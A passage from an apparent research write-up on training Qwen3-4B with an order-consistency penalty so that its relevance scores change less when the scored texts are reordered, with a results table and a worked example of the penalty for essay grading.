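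The first term keeps the scores accurate, and the second penalises differences between orders. Without the first term, the models learned to give scores that were consistent but unrelated to relevance. The targets came from the untrained model, and two orders per step were enough. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 18 collections. Ranking quality is a standard measure of the top ten results, and its best value is 1.

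| Scorer | Ranking quality | Overlap of the kept sets |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one order | 0.370 | 0.439 |
| Untrained, average of ten orders | 0.465 | 0.707 |
| Trained on one order | 0.449 | 0.656 |
| Trained on shuffled orders, no penalty | 0.455 | 0.760 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.459 | 0.835 |

The trained model kept more consistent sets with one order than the untrained model did with ten, at almost the same ranking quality. The gains were smaller when the models scored four competing answers to pick the best and the worst. Reordering changed that pair in 87.7% of comparisons before training and in 66.1% after training with the penalty. Averaging the untrained model's scores over ten orders lowered the rate to 63.6%.

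These experiments reordered the texts being scored. To apply the method to graded examples, a developer would shuffle the examples and score the same essay after each order. With two orders, the penalty is a quarter of the squared difference between the scores, so scores of 3.2 and 2.8 would add 0.04 times $\lambda$ to the training loss. Using human grades as the targets might also correct the model's severity. The method may not need much data, since training with the penalty on 1,000 search queries gave more stable scores than training on order-averaged targets for 30,000.
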